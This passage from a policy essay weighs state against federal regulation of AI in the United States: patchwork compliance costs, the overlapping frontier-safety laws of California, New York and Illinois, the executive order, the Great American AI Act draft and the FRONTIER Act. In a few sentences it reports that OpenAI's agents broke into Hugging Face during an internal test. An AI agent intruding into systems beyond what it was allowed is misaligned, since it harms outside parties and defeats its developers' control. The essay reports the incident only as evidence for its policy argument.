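Legislators knew about abusive loans and identity theft before they passed these laws. Congress had restricted predatory mortgages in 1994 and made identity theft a federal crime in 1998. But nobody knew how large either problem would become or which remedies would work. The two cases are therefore evidence about harms that people have described but cannot measure well. They offer little guidance on the harms Furlong had in mind, except that the lending laws happened to help in the financial crisis.

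Both harms also consisted of many similar events, so a legislature could see defaults or complaints rising, change a rule and check the next year's figures. Some AI harms will follow this pattern, including discrimination in hiring and fraud with cloned voices. An epidemic that begins with a model's advice would not, because there would be no earlier, smaller epidemics to show a state that its rule was too weak. Mortgages and stolen records also clearly belong to the state where the borrower or victim lives, while an AI system may harm people in a state with no connection to the place where a company trained it.

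AI also differs in how quickly it changes. Early studies of North Carolina's lending law appeared in 2004, five years after the state passed it. Ding and colleagues published their study of the federal exemption six years after it took effect, and the first study of breach laws came five years after California's took effect. An AI company may replace its best model several times a year, so an evaluation could arrive when the systems it describes are no longer in use.

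Among AI laws, the duty to report incidents closely resembles breach notification. Kesari's results suggest that such a duty works better when a regulator receives the report, as in California and New York. They also give some reason to worry about Arnold and Llerena's proposal to report anything unexpected, since requiring notice of low-risk breaches seemed to backfire. The parallel is loose, because those notices went to consumers, and an agency with trained staff might handle many minor reports better.

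The choice of cases also favors the states. People remember North Carolina's lending law because a mortgage crisis followed, and California's breach law because every other state copied it. Without the crisis, fewer economists would have studied the lending laws, and critics might now cite them as needless interference with credit. A fair test would take every state law passed on a new product or practice during some period, including the forgotten ones, and count how many had proved useful ten or twenty years later.

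Such a list would include some embarrassing laws. In the late nineteenth century many states restricted margarine, then a new product, in the name of preventing fraud and protecting health. New Hampshire made sellers dye it pink until the Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 1898. Wisconsin banned yellow margarine in 1895 and did not repeal the ban until 1967. The ban protected the state's dairy farmers, who had a strong interest in keeping it. Colorado, by contrast, rewrote its AI act within two years, as the affected companies pressed for the change.

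## The objection that state laws fragment the market

Wisconsin's margarine ban mainly governed what people in Wisconsin could buy, but an AI law in one state may affect customers in every state, because AI companies usually offer the same software nationwide. Critics of state AI laws argue that fifty legislatures will fragment the national market, creating a patchwork of fifty sets of rules. They dispute the fourth premise, that the burden of leaving states free to act is smaller than the harm their responses would avoid.

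### The case for one set of rules

Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, warned in May 2025 that companies faced the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". His testimony to a House subcommittee that September, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), set out his reasoning more fully. It began with the Constitution, which gives Congress power over interstate commerce so that it can remove barriers between the states. AI systems also become more useful as more people use them, so a rule that makes it harder to share data or win users across state lines can cost much more than the paperwork it requires.

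A company also has to read each statute to find out whether it applies. Thierer pointed out that state bills define terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision" in different ways, and that some define AI itself differently. Reading a law costs a firm of five people about as much as a firm of fifty thousand. In testimony quoted by The Washington Times (2025), he asked legislators to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage who faces hundreds of definitions and requirements. If he is right, laws meant to restrain the largest AI companies may protect them from competitors.

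Thierer's other complaint is that large states could make AI policy for the whole country. When he testified, California was considering almost 50 AI bills and New York more than 130. In testimony to another House committee, he called this danger the "Sacramento Effect". He cited the law professor Dan Burk, who argued in 1997 that if every online service follows the strictest state's rule, no state can try a lighter one. Burk's argument is a good reply to the claim that states are laboratories.

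In *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that data does not naturally stop at state borders, so virtually all economic activity involving AI is interstate commerce. It also thinks most state bills on the design of AI are guesses about future technology. It argues that a wrong guess does more harm than an outdated rule because it changes how the technology develops, and people may never learn what they lost. The foundation would like every government to show restraint, but thinks it "all but impossible" to expect that of fifty statehouses.

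The objection also has Democratic supporters. Governor Jared Polis is the most awkward of them for defenders of state power, because he signed Colorado's 2024 act. In his signing letter he wrote that the federal government should deal with discrimination by AI, to "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators". A year later his office said that he supported preempting state law "for several years" while Congress wrote "a true 50-state solution", according to Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*. It added that a patchwork of state laws would leave consumers worse off. KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025) reported that he would have preferred a moratorium shorter than ten years.

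Polis changed his emphasis after the moratorium failed. In December 2025 he still wanted a national framework but was encouraged that Colorado could write a better law itself, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025). The following May, with the replacement bill awaiting his signature, he said he had vetoed other bills that would hurt the technology sector and opposed more, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Polis tells Colorado lawmakers to go easy on tech regulations* (2026).

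Polis wants one national law that regulates AI and protects consumers, and he would accept several years without new state protections to get it. The weakness in his position is that during those years Congress might not pass such a law and an unfamiliar harm might appear.

### Conflict, accumulation and dominance

People who complain of a patchwork of state laws may mean any of three problems. The laws may conflict, so that a company cannot obey one without breaking another. They may accumulate, so that a company can obey them all but each adds work. Or one state may dominate, because companies follow its law everywhere rather than make a separate product for the other states.

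Conflict between state laws would be the most serious problem, but it seems to be rare. As of June 2025, O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, knew of no clear case in which obeying two states' AI laws was impossible. Her example of a burden was the accumulation of requirements from Colorado and Utah, whose different disclosure rules would oblige companies to run a separate process for each state.

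Many states have passed chatbot laws since then, so her observation may be out of date. But the industry's recent complaints are still mostly about the accumulation of laws. On 1 December, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) announced a trade association's survey of that year's bills. The announcement lists varying definitions, duties and enforcement standards as problems, but doesn't identify any two laws that a company could not obey together.

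Conflicts could still arise over children's use of chatbots. One state might require operators to check users' ages by collecting identity documents, while another forbids them to collect such data from children. Congress could settle such a conflict with a narrow law about age checks and leave other state AI laws in place.

Compliance costs accumulate less when one state's rule dominates. If every company follows California's rule nationwide, each bears the cost of one strict rule instead of fifty different ones. Thierer can consistently worry about both dominance and accumulation, since California may dominate on some subjects while states go their own way on others. But dominance is mainly a problem of legitimacy, because a Texan who uses the software could not vote for the California legislators who shaped it.

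A small state can have the same effect if its penalties are severe enough. Tennessee's SB 1493 makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, adds that people can sue for $150,000 and that courts can order a company to shut down or retrain a model. A developer that trains one model for the whole country might have to change it everywhere or leave Tennessee.

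Laws about how people use AI rarely affect what is sold in other states. Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, compares regulating AI developers to telling carmakers what cars to build, and regulating AI use to telling drivers how fast to go. New Hampshire can punish a campaign for using a deepfake without changing what software is sold in Vermont. Lichfield accepts the case for a moratorium on state laws that constrain developers, but he would let states regulate uses as much as they like.

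### How many laws there are

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended preemption in 2026 by citing 1,200 state bills and saying that the fifty states were going in fifty directions. The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on companies, since most bills fail and many that pass require nothing of private companies.

| Year | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
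| 2024 | 634 (MultiState) | 99 (MultiState) |
| 2025 | 1,208 (MultiState) | 144 (MultiState); 159 (Babwah Brennen) |
| 2026 | More than 1,500 (Engine) | 109 by 1 July (Babwah Brennen) |

About 12% of the 2025 state AI bills became law, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports a count kept by a research centre at New York University, which includes somewhat more laws.

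States passed fewer laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, when the university counted 121, and the number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29. Babwah Brennen thinks federal pressure may explain part of the drop, but found no simple pattern by party or by the amount of broadband money at stake. Several legislatures were still in session in July, and California later enacted more laws on chatbots and digital replicas of real people.

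Other trackers count different things. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) includes only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and finds 210 of them in 2025, of which about 20 passed. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 bills aimed at the private sector that year, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). The Conference's broader tracker already listed more than 800 bills by 20 March 2026, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). The number a speaker cites for the same year can therefore range from about 200 to 1,200, depending on the tracker.

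MultiState's breakdown of the 144 laws from 2025 is more useful. Of these, 27 contained no mandates and took steps such as setting up study groups, 22 applied only to government, and 67 restricted particular uses of AI, especially deepfakes. Only 28 put specific duties on private developers or deployers (companies that use AI in their own products and decisions). MultiState counts the two groups together, so at most 28 of the laws bound developers, and most of the 28 were narrow. Two, in California and New York, set broad safety duties for frontier developers.

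Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, reached a similar result over a longer period. Hayden read 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and found that 33, in 12 states, contained rules for developers or deployers. Hayden concluded that the states were converging on what Americans want. The small number is a fair answer to Sacks, but it depends on how one classifies a law, and 33 in three years looks low beside MultiState's count of 28 in one year. The claim of consensus is weaker because Hayden groups laws by theme, and two states that both require disclosure can still disagree about what a company must disclose and when.

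An earlier reply from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has the same problem. In May 2025 its directors, Kak and Myers-West, wrote that the patchwork claim was "not grounded in fact". They pointed out that two-thirds of states had laws against AI-generated deepfake pornography and half had laws on deceptive election material, and they described state rules as targeted and easy to administer. Their examples show that legislatures mostly chose the same few subjects and avoided sweeping rules, but not that a company could satisfy all of the laws with one procedure.

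### How far the frontier laws overlap

The laws for frontier developers are the best test of this objection, because three states have regulated the same companies for the same purpose. Illinois joined California and New York when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026.

| Duty of a large frontier developer | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
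| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
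| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The comparison draws mainly on KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) and, for whistleblowers, on the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms Illinois's 72-hour deadline.

All three laws share five of the seven duties, though their deadlines for one of those duties differ. The California and New York laws are closer still, with identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports and the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul, who had said in September 2025 that differing state rules were not "a model for inspiring innovation", negotiated changes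 to bring the RAISE Act into line with California's law.

The remaining differences mostly create extra work rather than conflicts. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three ordinary deadlines, but it must file with a different agency in each state. The differences could also grow. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses that a new office in New York can make further rules, and concludes that the state has set another standard of its own.

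Illinois adds the largest new cost because it requires independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither of the other states does. The auditor must check each year whether the company has complied with the safety framework rules, and the company must publish a summary of the findings. An audit could easily cost more than adapting a document the company has already written for California, so counting shared duties overstates how much of the cost the laws share.

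CSIS attributes the similarity partly to the fact that many of the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups commented on bill after bill, and that legislators in different states coordinated their work. The most demanding proposals also failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but none of the newer frontier bills that CSIS studied in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan includes that requirement. California and New York each considered mandatory outside evaluations but dropped them.

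What survived has some unexpected supporters. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. OpenAI had opposed earlier bills of this kind but endorsed the Illinois one, describing the process as a sort of reverse federalism in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

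This convergence answers the complaint about accumulation but strengthens the one about dominance. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) concludes that the three states have effectively created a national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in those states as well as everywhere else. Some supporters of the Illinois law wanted this. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as part of a push for a national framework that the states would build in place of a federal one. Thierer objected to more than disagreement among the states, so he would presumably find this agreement just as troubling.

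The chatbot laws overlap less. Fourteen passed in the first half of 2026, and Babwah Brennen finds that most build on the California and New York laws. The chatbot laws differ on age checks, parental supervision and whether an injured person can sue. These differences would affect a company that runs a tutoring or companionship service in twenty states much more than the gap between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline would affect a frontier developer.

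### What overlap does to the cost

The cost of complying with several states' AI laws depends on how much the laws overlap. Suppose that complying with one state's law costs a company f a year, and that n states have such laws. Let s be the share of each additional state's compliance work that the company has already done for the first state. The total yearly cost is f × [1 + (n − 1)(1 − s)].

The following figures are illustrative, with f set at $100,000.

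| Number of states | 90% in common (s = 0.9) | 50% in common (s = 0.5) | Nothing in common (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $120,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 20 | $290,000 | $1.05 million | $2 million |
| 50 | $590,000 | $2.55 million | $5 million |

Complying with fifty state laws that are 90% alike costs this company less than complying with twenty that are half alike. Each additional state law adds some cost, but most of that cost disappears when a legislature copies its neighbour's definitions.

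Only part of each total comes from fragmentation. If Congress passed one national law with the same duties, the company would still pay $100,000. With twenty states, fragmentation costs it $190,000 at the higher overlap and $950,000 at the lower one. A moratorium with no federal law to replace the state laws would save the company the full total, but only by removing the protections along with the differences between them.

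The formula is crude. It treats each state's distinctive duties as unique, although the twentieth state may well copy something from the seventh, which would lower the total. It also leaves out the cost of tracking bills that never pass, of lawsuits, and of abandoned or delayed products. A true conflict between two laws does not fit the formula, because the company would have to make separate products or leave a state.

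Real values for f are hard to find. The Reason Foundation cites Will Rinehart's estimate that a California rule on automated decisions would cost each company about $20,000 in the first year. At that price, complying with similar rules in twenty states would cost $58,000 if they overlapped by 90% and $210,000 if they overlapped by 50%. Rinehart's estimate covers one rule in one state, and a frontier developer's safety framework would surely cost far more.

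### Small companies and size thresholds

A $290,000 cost would be 14.5% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $2 million, but less than 0.06% for a company that earns $500 million. Legislators can address this by exempting small companies, as the three frontier states did by reserving the fullest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Very few companies are that large and also train models above the frontier laws' computing threshold. In May 2026 CSIS found only three models above it in public estimates by Epoch AI, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so the true number was probably higher, and KPMG expects it to rise quickly by 2030. Even so, the frontier laws are a poor example of a burden on small startups.

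Engine replies that start-ups build their products on the large companies' models, so rules for the largest developers still affect them. Start-ups may pay higher prices or wait longer for a new model. But a developer can spread the cost of a safety report across millions of customers, so a rule that changes what the model can do, like Tennessee's, would probably affect start-ups more than a reporting rule would.

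Thresholds have a serious drawback as a way to guard against unforeseen harm, because a small company's model may be dangerous. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones, or more so. A legislature that exempts small firms to keep compliance costs down also gives up early information about what those firms build.

Many laws on the use of AI protect small companies less. Engine complains that Georgia's chatbot law covers chatbots inside other platforms without exemption, and that Oregon's exposes small firms to lawsuits they cannot afford to fight. In 2025, Colorado's legislature considered a bill to exempt businesses with less than $10 million in investment and $5 million in revenue, but it failed. Lawmakers who want to keep state power could address much of the small-business complaint by writing such exemptions more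 often.

### What researchers have measured

Critics of state AI laws often take their evidence from privacy law, where businesses have complained for years about California's Consumer Privacy Act. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* cites these complaints and describes states as both laboratories of democracy and obstacles to national consistency.

The best-known estimate comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives money from technology companies. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022) estimated that if all fifty states passed privacy laws and Congress did not, the laws would cost out-of-state businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. Small businesses would bear $20 billion to $23 billion of the yearly cost.

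The foundation's figures are projections that combine compliance costs, such as privacy staff and answering customers' requests for their data, with wider losses, such as less effective advertising. Much of that cost comes from strict privacy rules themselves, whether state or federal. In 2019 the foundation estimated that a single strict federal privacy law would cost about $122 billion a year, which suggests that strictness affects its totals more than differences between states do. The 2022 figure also leaves out whatever people gain from privacy. About twenty states now have broad privacy laws, and many of them copied Virginia's, so the scenario behind that figure has only partly come about.

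Joseph Kalmenovitz, Michelle Lowry and Ekaterina Volkova provide better evidence in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, published in the Journal of Finance in 2025. They studied what happens when several federal agencies oversee the same subject. They sorted the full text of the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, into topics and measured how widely each topic was spread among agencies. They then used companies' annual reports to estimate how much each topic mattered to each company.

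Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that companies exposed to topics with more fragmented regulation had higher costs and lower productivity, profitability and growth. Fewer new firms entered the affected industries, and small firms were more likely to leave. The researchers traced these effects partly to duplicated rules but more to inconsistent ones. This supports the distinction between accumulation and conflict, because two agencies that require the same thing do less harm than two that require different things.

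The study is of limited use here because it covers federal agencies, not states. A company can avoid a Tennessee law by not offering its product there, but leaving one state does not free it from a federal agency. State legislatures can also copy each other's statutes word for word, as New York largely did, while two federal agencies usually work under different statutes and for different purposes. But fifty states could produce more variation than a handful of agencies. The study's measure also relies on text, and companies in fragmented fields may differ from others in ways the statistics do not capture. The study makes it plausible that inconsistent AI laws would hurt small firms, but it does not provide a basis for estimating how much.

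### The constitutional limit

A company that thinks a state's AI law burdens the national market can sue even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Supreme Court reads the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce to Congress as also limiting the states, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state can rarely favour its own businesses legally over those of other states. Even if a law treats both alike, a court can still strike it down under Pike v. Bruce Church (1970) when its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

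Thierer relied on this balancing test in his testimony, but the Supreme Court made the test harder to use in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, wherever the farm was. The state produces almost none of the pork it eats and buys about 13% of the country's supply, so the law mostly changed farming elsewhere. The producers argued that a state may not control business outside its borders.

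No justice accepted a general rule against state laws with such effects. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that in a national market many state laws, perhaps most, influence behaviour in other states. The producers also lost on the balancing test, by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed about why. Some justices thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Others thought judges had no way to weigh a farmer's costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Six of the nine justices still accepted that courts may sometimes do this kind of balancing.

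AI developers could try to distinguish their case. A farmer can keep separate herds for California, but Frazier argues that AI companies do not train a separate model for each state. That difference would help show a heavy burden if a law governed training, but much less if the law only required developers to publish a safety framework, which leaves the model unchanged.

The balancing test would be especially hard to apply to a law against an unfamiliar harm, because neither the state nor the company could easily show how large the law's benefit was. Judges who hesitated to compare pork prices with animal welfare would probably hesitate here too. After Ross, companies that object to one state setting the national standard have a better chance with Congress than in court, provided the state treats local and outside companies alike.

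### Which conclusion the objection weakens

Most costs of fragmentation arise only when states use their power to legislate, so the objection is mainly an argument against using that power now. It is strongest where several states write detailed rules on the same subject without consulting one another. The first state to respond to a new danger does not cause costs to accumulate, because companies then have only one state law on the subject to follow.

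The earlier illustrative calculation valued the states' power to respond at about $420 million a year. If twenty states' AI laws cost each affected company $290,000 a year, the total cost would reach that value at about 1,450 companies, or at 400 companies if the laws cost each one $1.05 million. The figures on both sides are invented, but the comparison shows that states could cancel the benefit of keeping their power by writing careless laws before the harm appears.

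States' power to pass AI laws can cost companies money even when it goes unused, as Rinehart argued, because companies plan for laws that may pass. If a start-up sees a 30% chance that twenty states will pass chatbot laws with half their duties in common, its expected cost is $315,000 a year. That is slightly more than it would pay if twenty laws that were 90% alike were certain to pass. The large number of failed bills therefore matters more than Hayden and the AI Now Institute allow.

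The moratorium would also have left companies uncertain, and Weiser warned Congress that a broad ban with no federal rules in place would make known risks worse.

States can lower compliance costs by copying each other's laws, but the country then learns less from having fifty legislatures. A defender of state power therefore can't claim much of both low compliance costs and varied experiments on the same subject. Lichfield expects state laws to be messy and sometimes to conflict, but he accepts this because their differences would produce evidence for Congress.

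Dominance is harder to answer because it is an objection to states keeping their power to regulate AI, as well as to their using it now. As long as any state may regulate how companies train AI, a single legislature can change the product for everyone, and after Ross a court will probably not prevent it. Someone who finds that unacceptable could support barring state rules on AI development while leaving states free to regulate its use, which is close to Lichfield's position. But some dangers arise before anyone uses the product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a state that could regulate only the use of AI would have trouble requiring a developer to report an incident like that.

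## Federal limits on state AI law and what each would leave to the states

Congress could bar all state AI laws, or it could limit them by subject, for a fixed time or through conditions on federal money. The states could safely give up this power if Congress were sure to deal with new harms itself. The argument's second premise is that Congress may not act in time, and the seventeen months since the Senate vote are some evidence on whether it will.

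### The federal record since July 2025

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a general AI law nor a ban on state AI laws. The president, federal agencies and the states had all done more on AI than Congress.

| Period | Congress | President and agencies | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | Leaves preemption out of the defence bill | Executive order against state AI laws | California and New York sign frontier laws |
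| January to June 2026 | Two members publish the Great American AI Act draft | Voluntary model testing; export controls on a Claude model | About 109 AI laws of all kinds |
| July to early December 2026 | FRONTIER Act goes to committee | Export controls on the Claude model end | Illinois signs a frontier law; California sues OpenAI |

Supporters of preemption kept pursuing it after the 99 to 1 vote. Cruz promised to reintroduce the moratorium, and in September 2025 he published a legislative framework that included preemption, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank. That November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

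House Republican leaders then tried to put preemption into the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and few members want to block. Thirty-six attorneys general and about 280 state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose the move. The attorneys general argued that a technology changing this fast needs governments that can respond quickly. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the bill would not include preemption, and Trump signed it without preemption that month. Gridlock in Congress has therefore protected state power as well as delayed federal rules.

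On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband funding. He also asked two independent agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, to look for ways to override state laws, and asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

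An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot itself override a state law. Only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation authorised by Congress can do that. The Justice Department can sue, but a state can keep enforcing its law until a judge stops it, and the Supreme Court's decision on California pork made it hard to win by arguing that a state law burdens the national market. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested each federal preemption move since the order, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is right about a president acting alone, but an agency can override state law if Congress has given it the power. Federal pressure can also work without a court ruling, and may explain part of the fall in the number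 of state AI laws in early 2026.

In early June 2026 Trump signed another order, inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day government review. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, and it returned on 1 July. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the department's decision unprecedented and says it was made with powers that nobody designed for frontier AI and without due process for the company.

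The Fable episode shows that the federal government can sometimes act quickly even when Congress does not. But export controls suited that case because officials were worried about hacking and could restrict foreign access. They would do little about a chatbot that harmed users in Ohio. The states also learn little from the voluntary reviews. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about them.

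In June, the House Science Committee approved several AI bills, including one for voluntary guidelines on preparing federal data for AI, which passed 29 to 0, according to House Science Committee Republicans. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in mid-September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills. The most ambitious of them, the FRONTIER Act, had not advanced since the House sent it to two committees on 23 July, according to a September copy of LegiScan's record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

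Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and will take control in January. Bills not passed by then will lapse. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks it could lead to a federal standard. A Democratic Congress would still need either the signature of a president who wants state laws preempted or enough votes to override a veto, so Jung's point that preemption requires a bipartisan compromise still holds.

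Congress can deal with a narrow harm that nearly everyone condemns. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. Virginia had passed a similar law six years earlier. The earlier illustrative calculation used a 70% chance that Congress will not have acted when a new harm appears. This record is consistent with that figure, but seventeen months is too short a period to confirm it. One severe incident might change how Congress behaves, but more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, which was serious, Congress had not passed a law in response.

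### The Great American AI Act draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and, Bullock writes, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her. The draft offered federal rules in return for preemption, while the moratorium would have replaced state laws with almost nothing.

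The federal duties would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, by the deadlines California sets. Those with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

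These definitions differ from the states' in ways that affect unfamiliar harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a developer would not have to report anything unless its revenue exceeded $50 million, a condition the state laws lack. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore be exempt. But the draft dropped the requirement that a catastrophe come from a single incident, and a company would have to report some incidents even if they injured nobody.

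Private auditors licensed by CAISI would check every six months whether the largest developers were following their plans and whether the plans were adequate. An auditor might have to file an extra report if a model showed unexpected capabilities that cast doubt on an earlier finding. This is probably the draft's best provision for unforeseen harms, because someone with access to the company's records would have to report a surprise without waiting for a new law. However, Bullock points out that the draft does not make clear what a developer must do if its auditor finds its safety measures inadequate.

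In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes training a model, setting its training objectives and deciding before release whether it is safe enough. Insurance Journal reported that states could not require companies to test models before release. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce generally applicable laws, and people could still sue for injuries.

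*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the affected laws. The draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws and preempt one California law, on disclosing training data, and part of another, on labelling AI-generated content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalising and preempting a law. In either case, the state could no longer enforce its own version.

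The bar could cover much more than that list. Bullock thinks courts would look at a law's effect as well as its wording. He cites a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as "a command to slaughterhouses", which federal law already governed. By that reasoning, a chatbot law that companies could obey only by retraining their models might count as regulating development, even if it were addressed to the businesses offering the chatbots. Bullock expects the bar to cover Colorado's replacement AI act and parts of a Texas law against AI made to produce child sexual abuse material.

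*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the split between development and use fails because developers do the core safety work before release, though it grants that the split has some intuitive appeal. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, a state could penalise a clinic for using it, but the best remedy might be to change how the developer trains the model.

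In June, 203 state legislators from both parties signed the letter against the draft. They came from 42 states, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. They cited "uncertainty and new risks", repeating the argument of 2025, but the bar they now opposed was less than a third as long and came with federal rules. ARI's president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling", meaning a national rule that states may not exceed. That is accurate for California, but residents of the many states with no frontier law would have gained protections they lack.

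The sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, emphasized this gain in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They wrote that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all fifty, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". Under their proposal, state attorneys general could ask to receive incident and audit reports and could help enforce the federal rules. Trahan's office said this would mean "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". It also argued that the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject.

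Bullock opposed the draft as written, but he gives its sponsors another argument. He argues that the federal government has far more expertise than any state, and that it will need years to build the capacity to regulate dangerous models. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which now receives $15 million. By contrast, the Illinois law gives no state agency explicit power to write rules. Companies there will choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock fears that auditors will compete to be the least demanding.

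The bar on state laws would have expired after three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the transparency and audit duties would have expired with it. Congress would then have had to renew both or let the states regulate AI development again. Companies that wanted to keep the bar and safety groups that wanted to keep the audits would each have had a reason to negotiate. But the bar would have stopped states from passing new laws on AI development in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Bullock considers this its most serious drawback, because he expects the risks of those years to prompt laws that no state would have passed in 2026.

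### The narrower FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the bill, said the incident was exactly the kind that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

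| | Moratorium, House version | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws barred | Nearly all AI-specific laws | Laws specifically regulating model development | New duties on developers in three areas of frontier safety |
| Length of the bar | Ten years | Three years | No stated limit |
| New federal duties | None | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | The same, in tiers by company size |
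| Federal power to halt a model | None | None | Emergency orders |

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains both the emergency power and the bar, which covers disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still pass laws to protect minors, regulate people and businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own agencies. King reports that Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". ARI was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In seven weeks, critics, including the 203 legislators, had helped to narrow the bar from every state law about development to a few kinds of duty.

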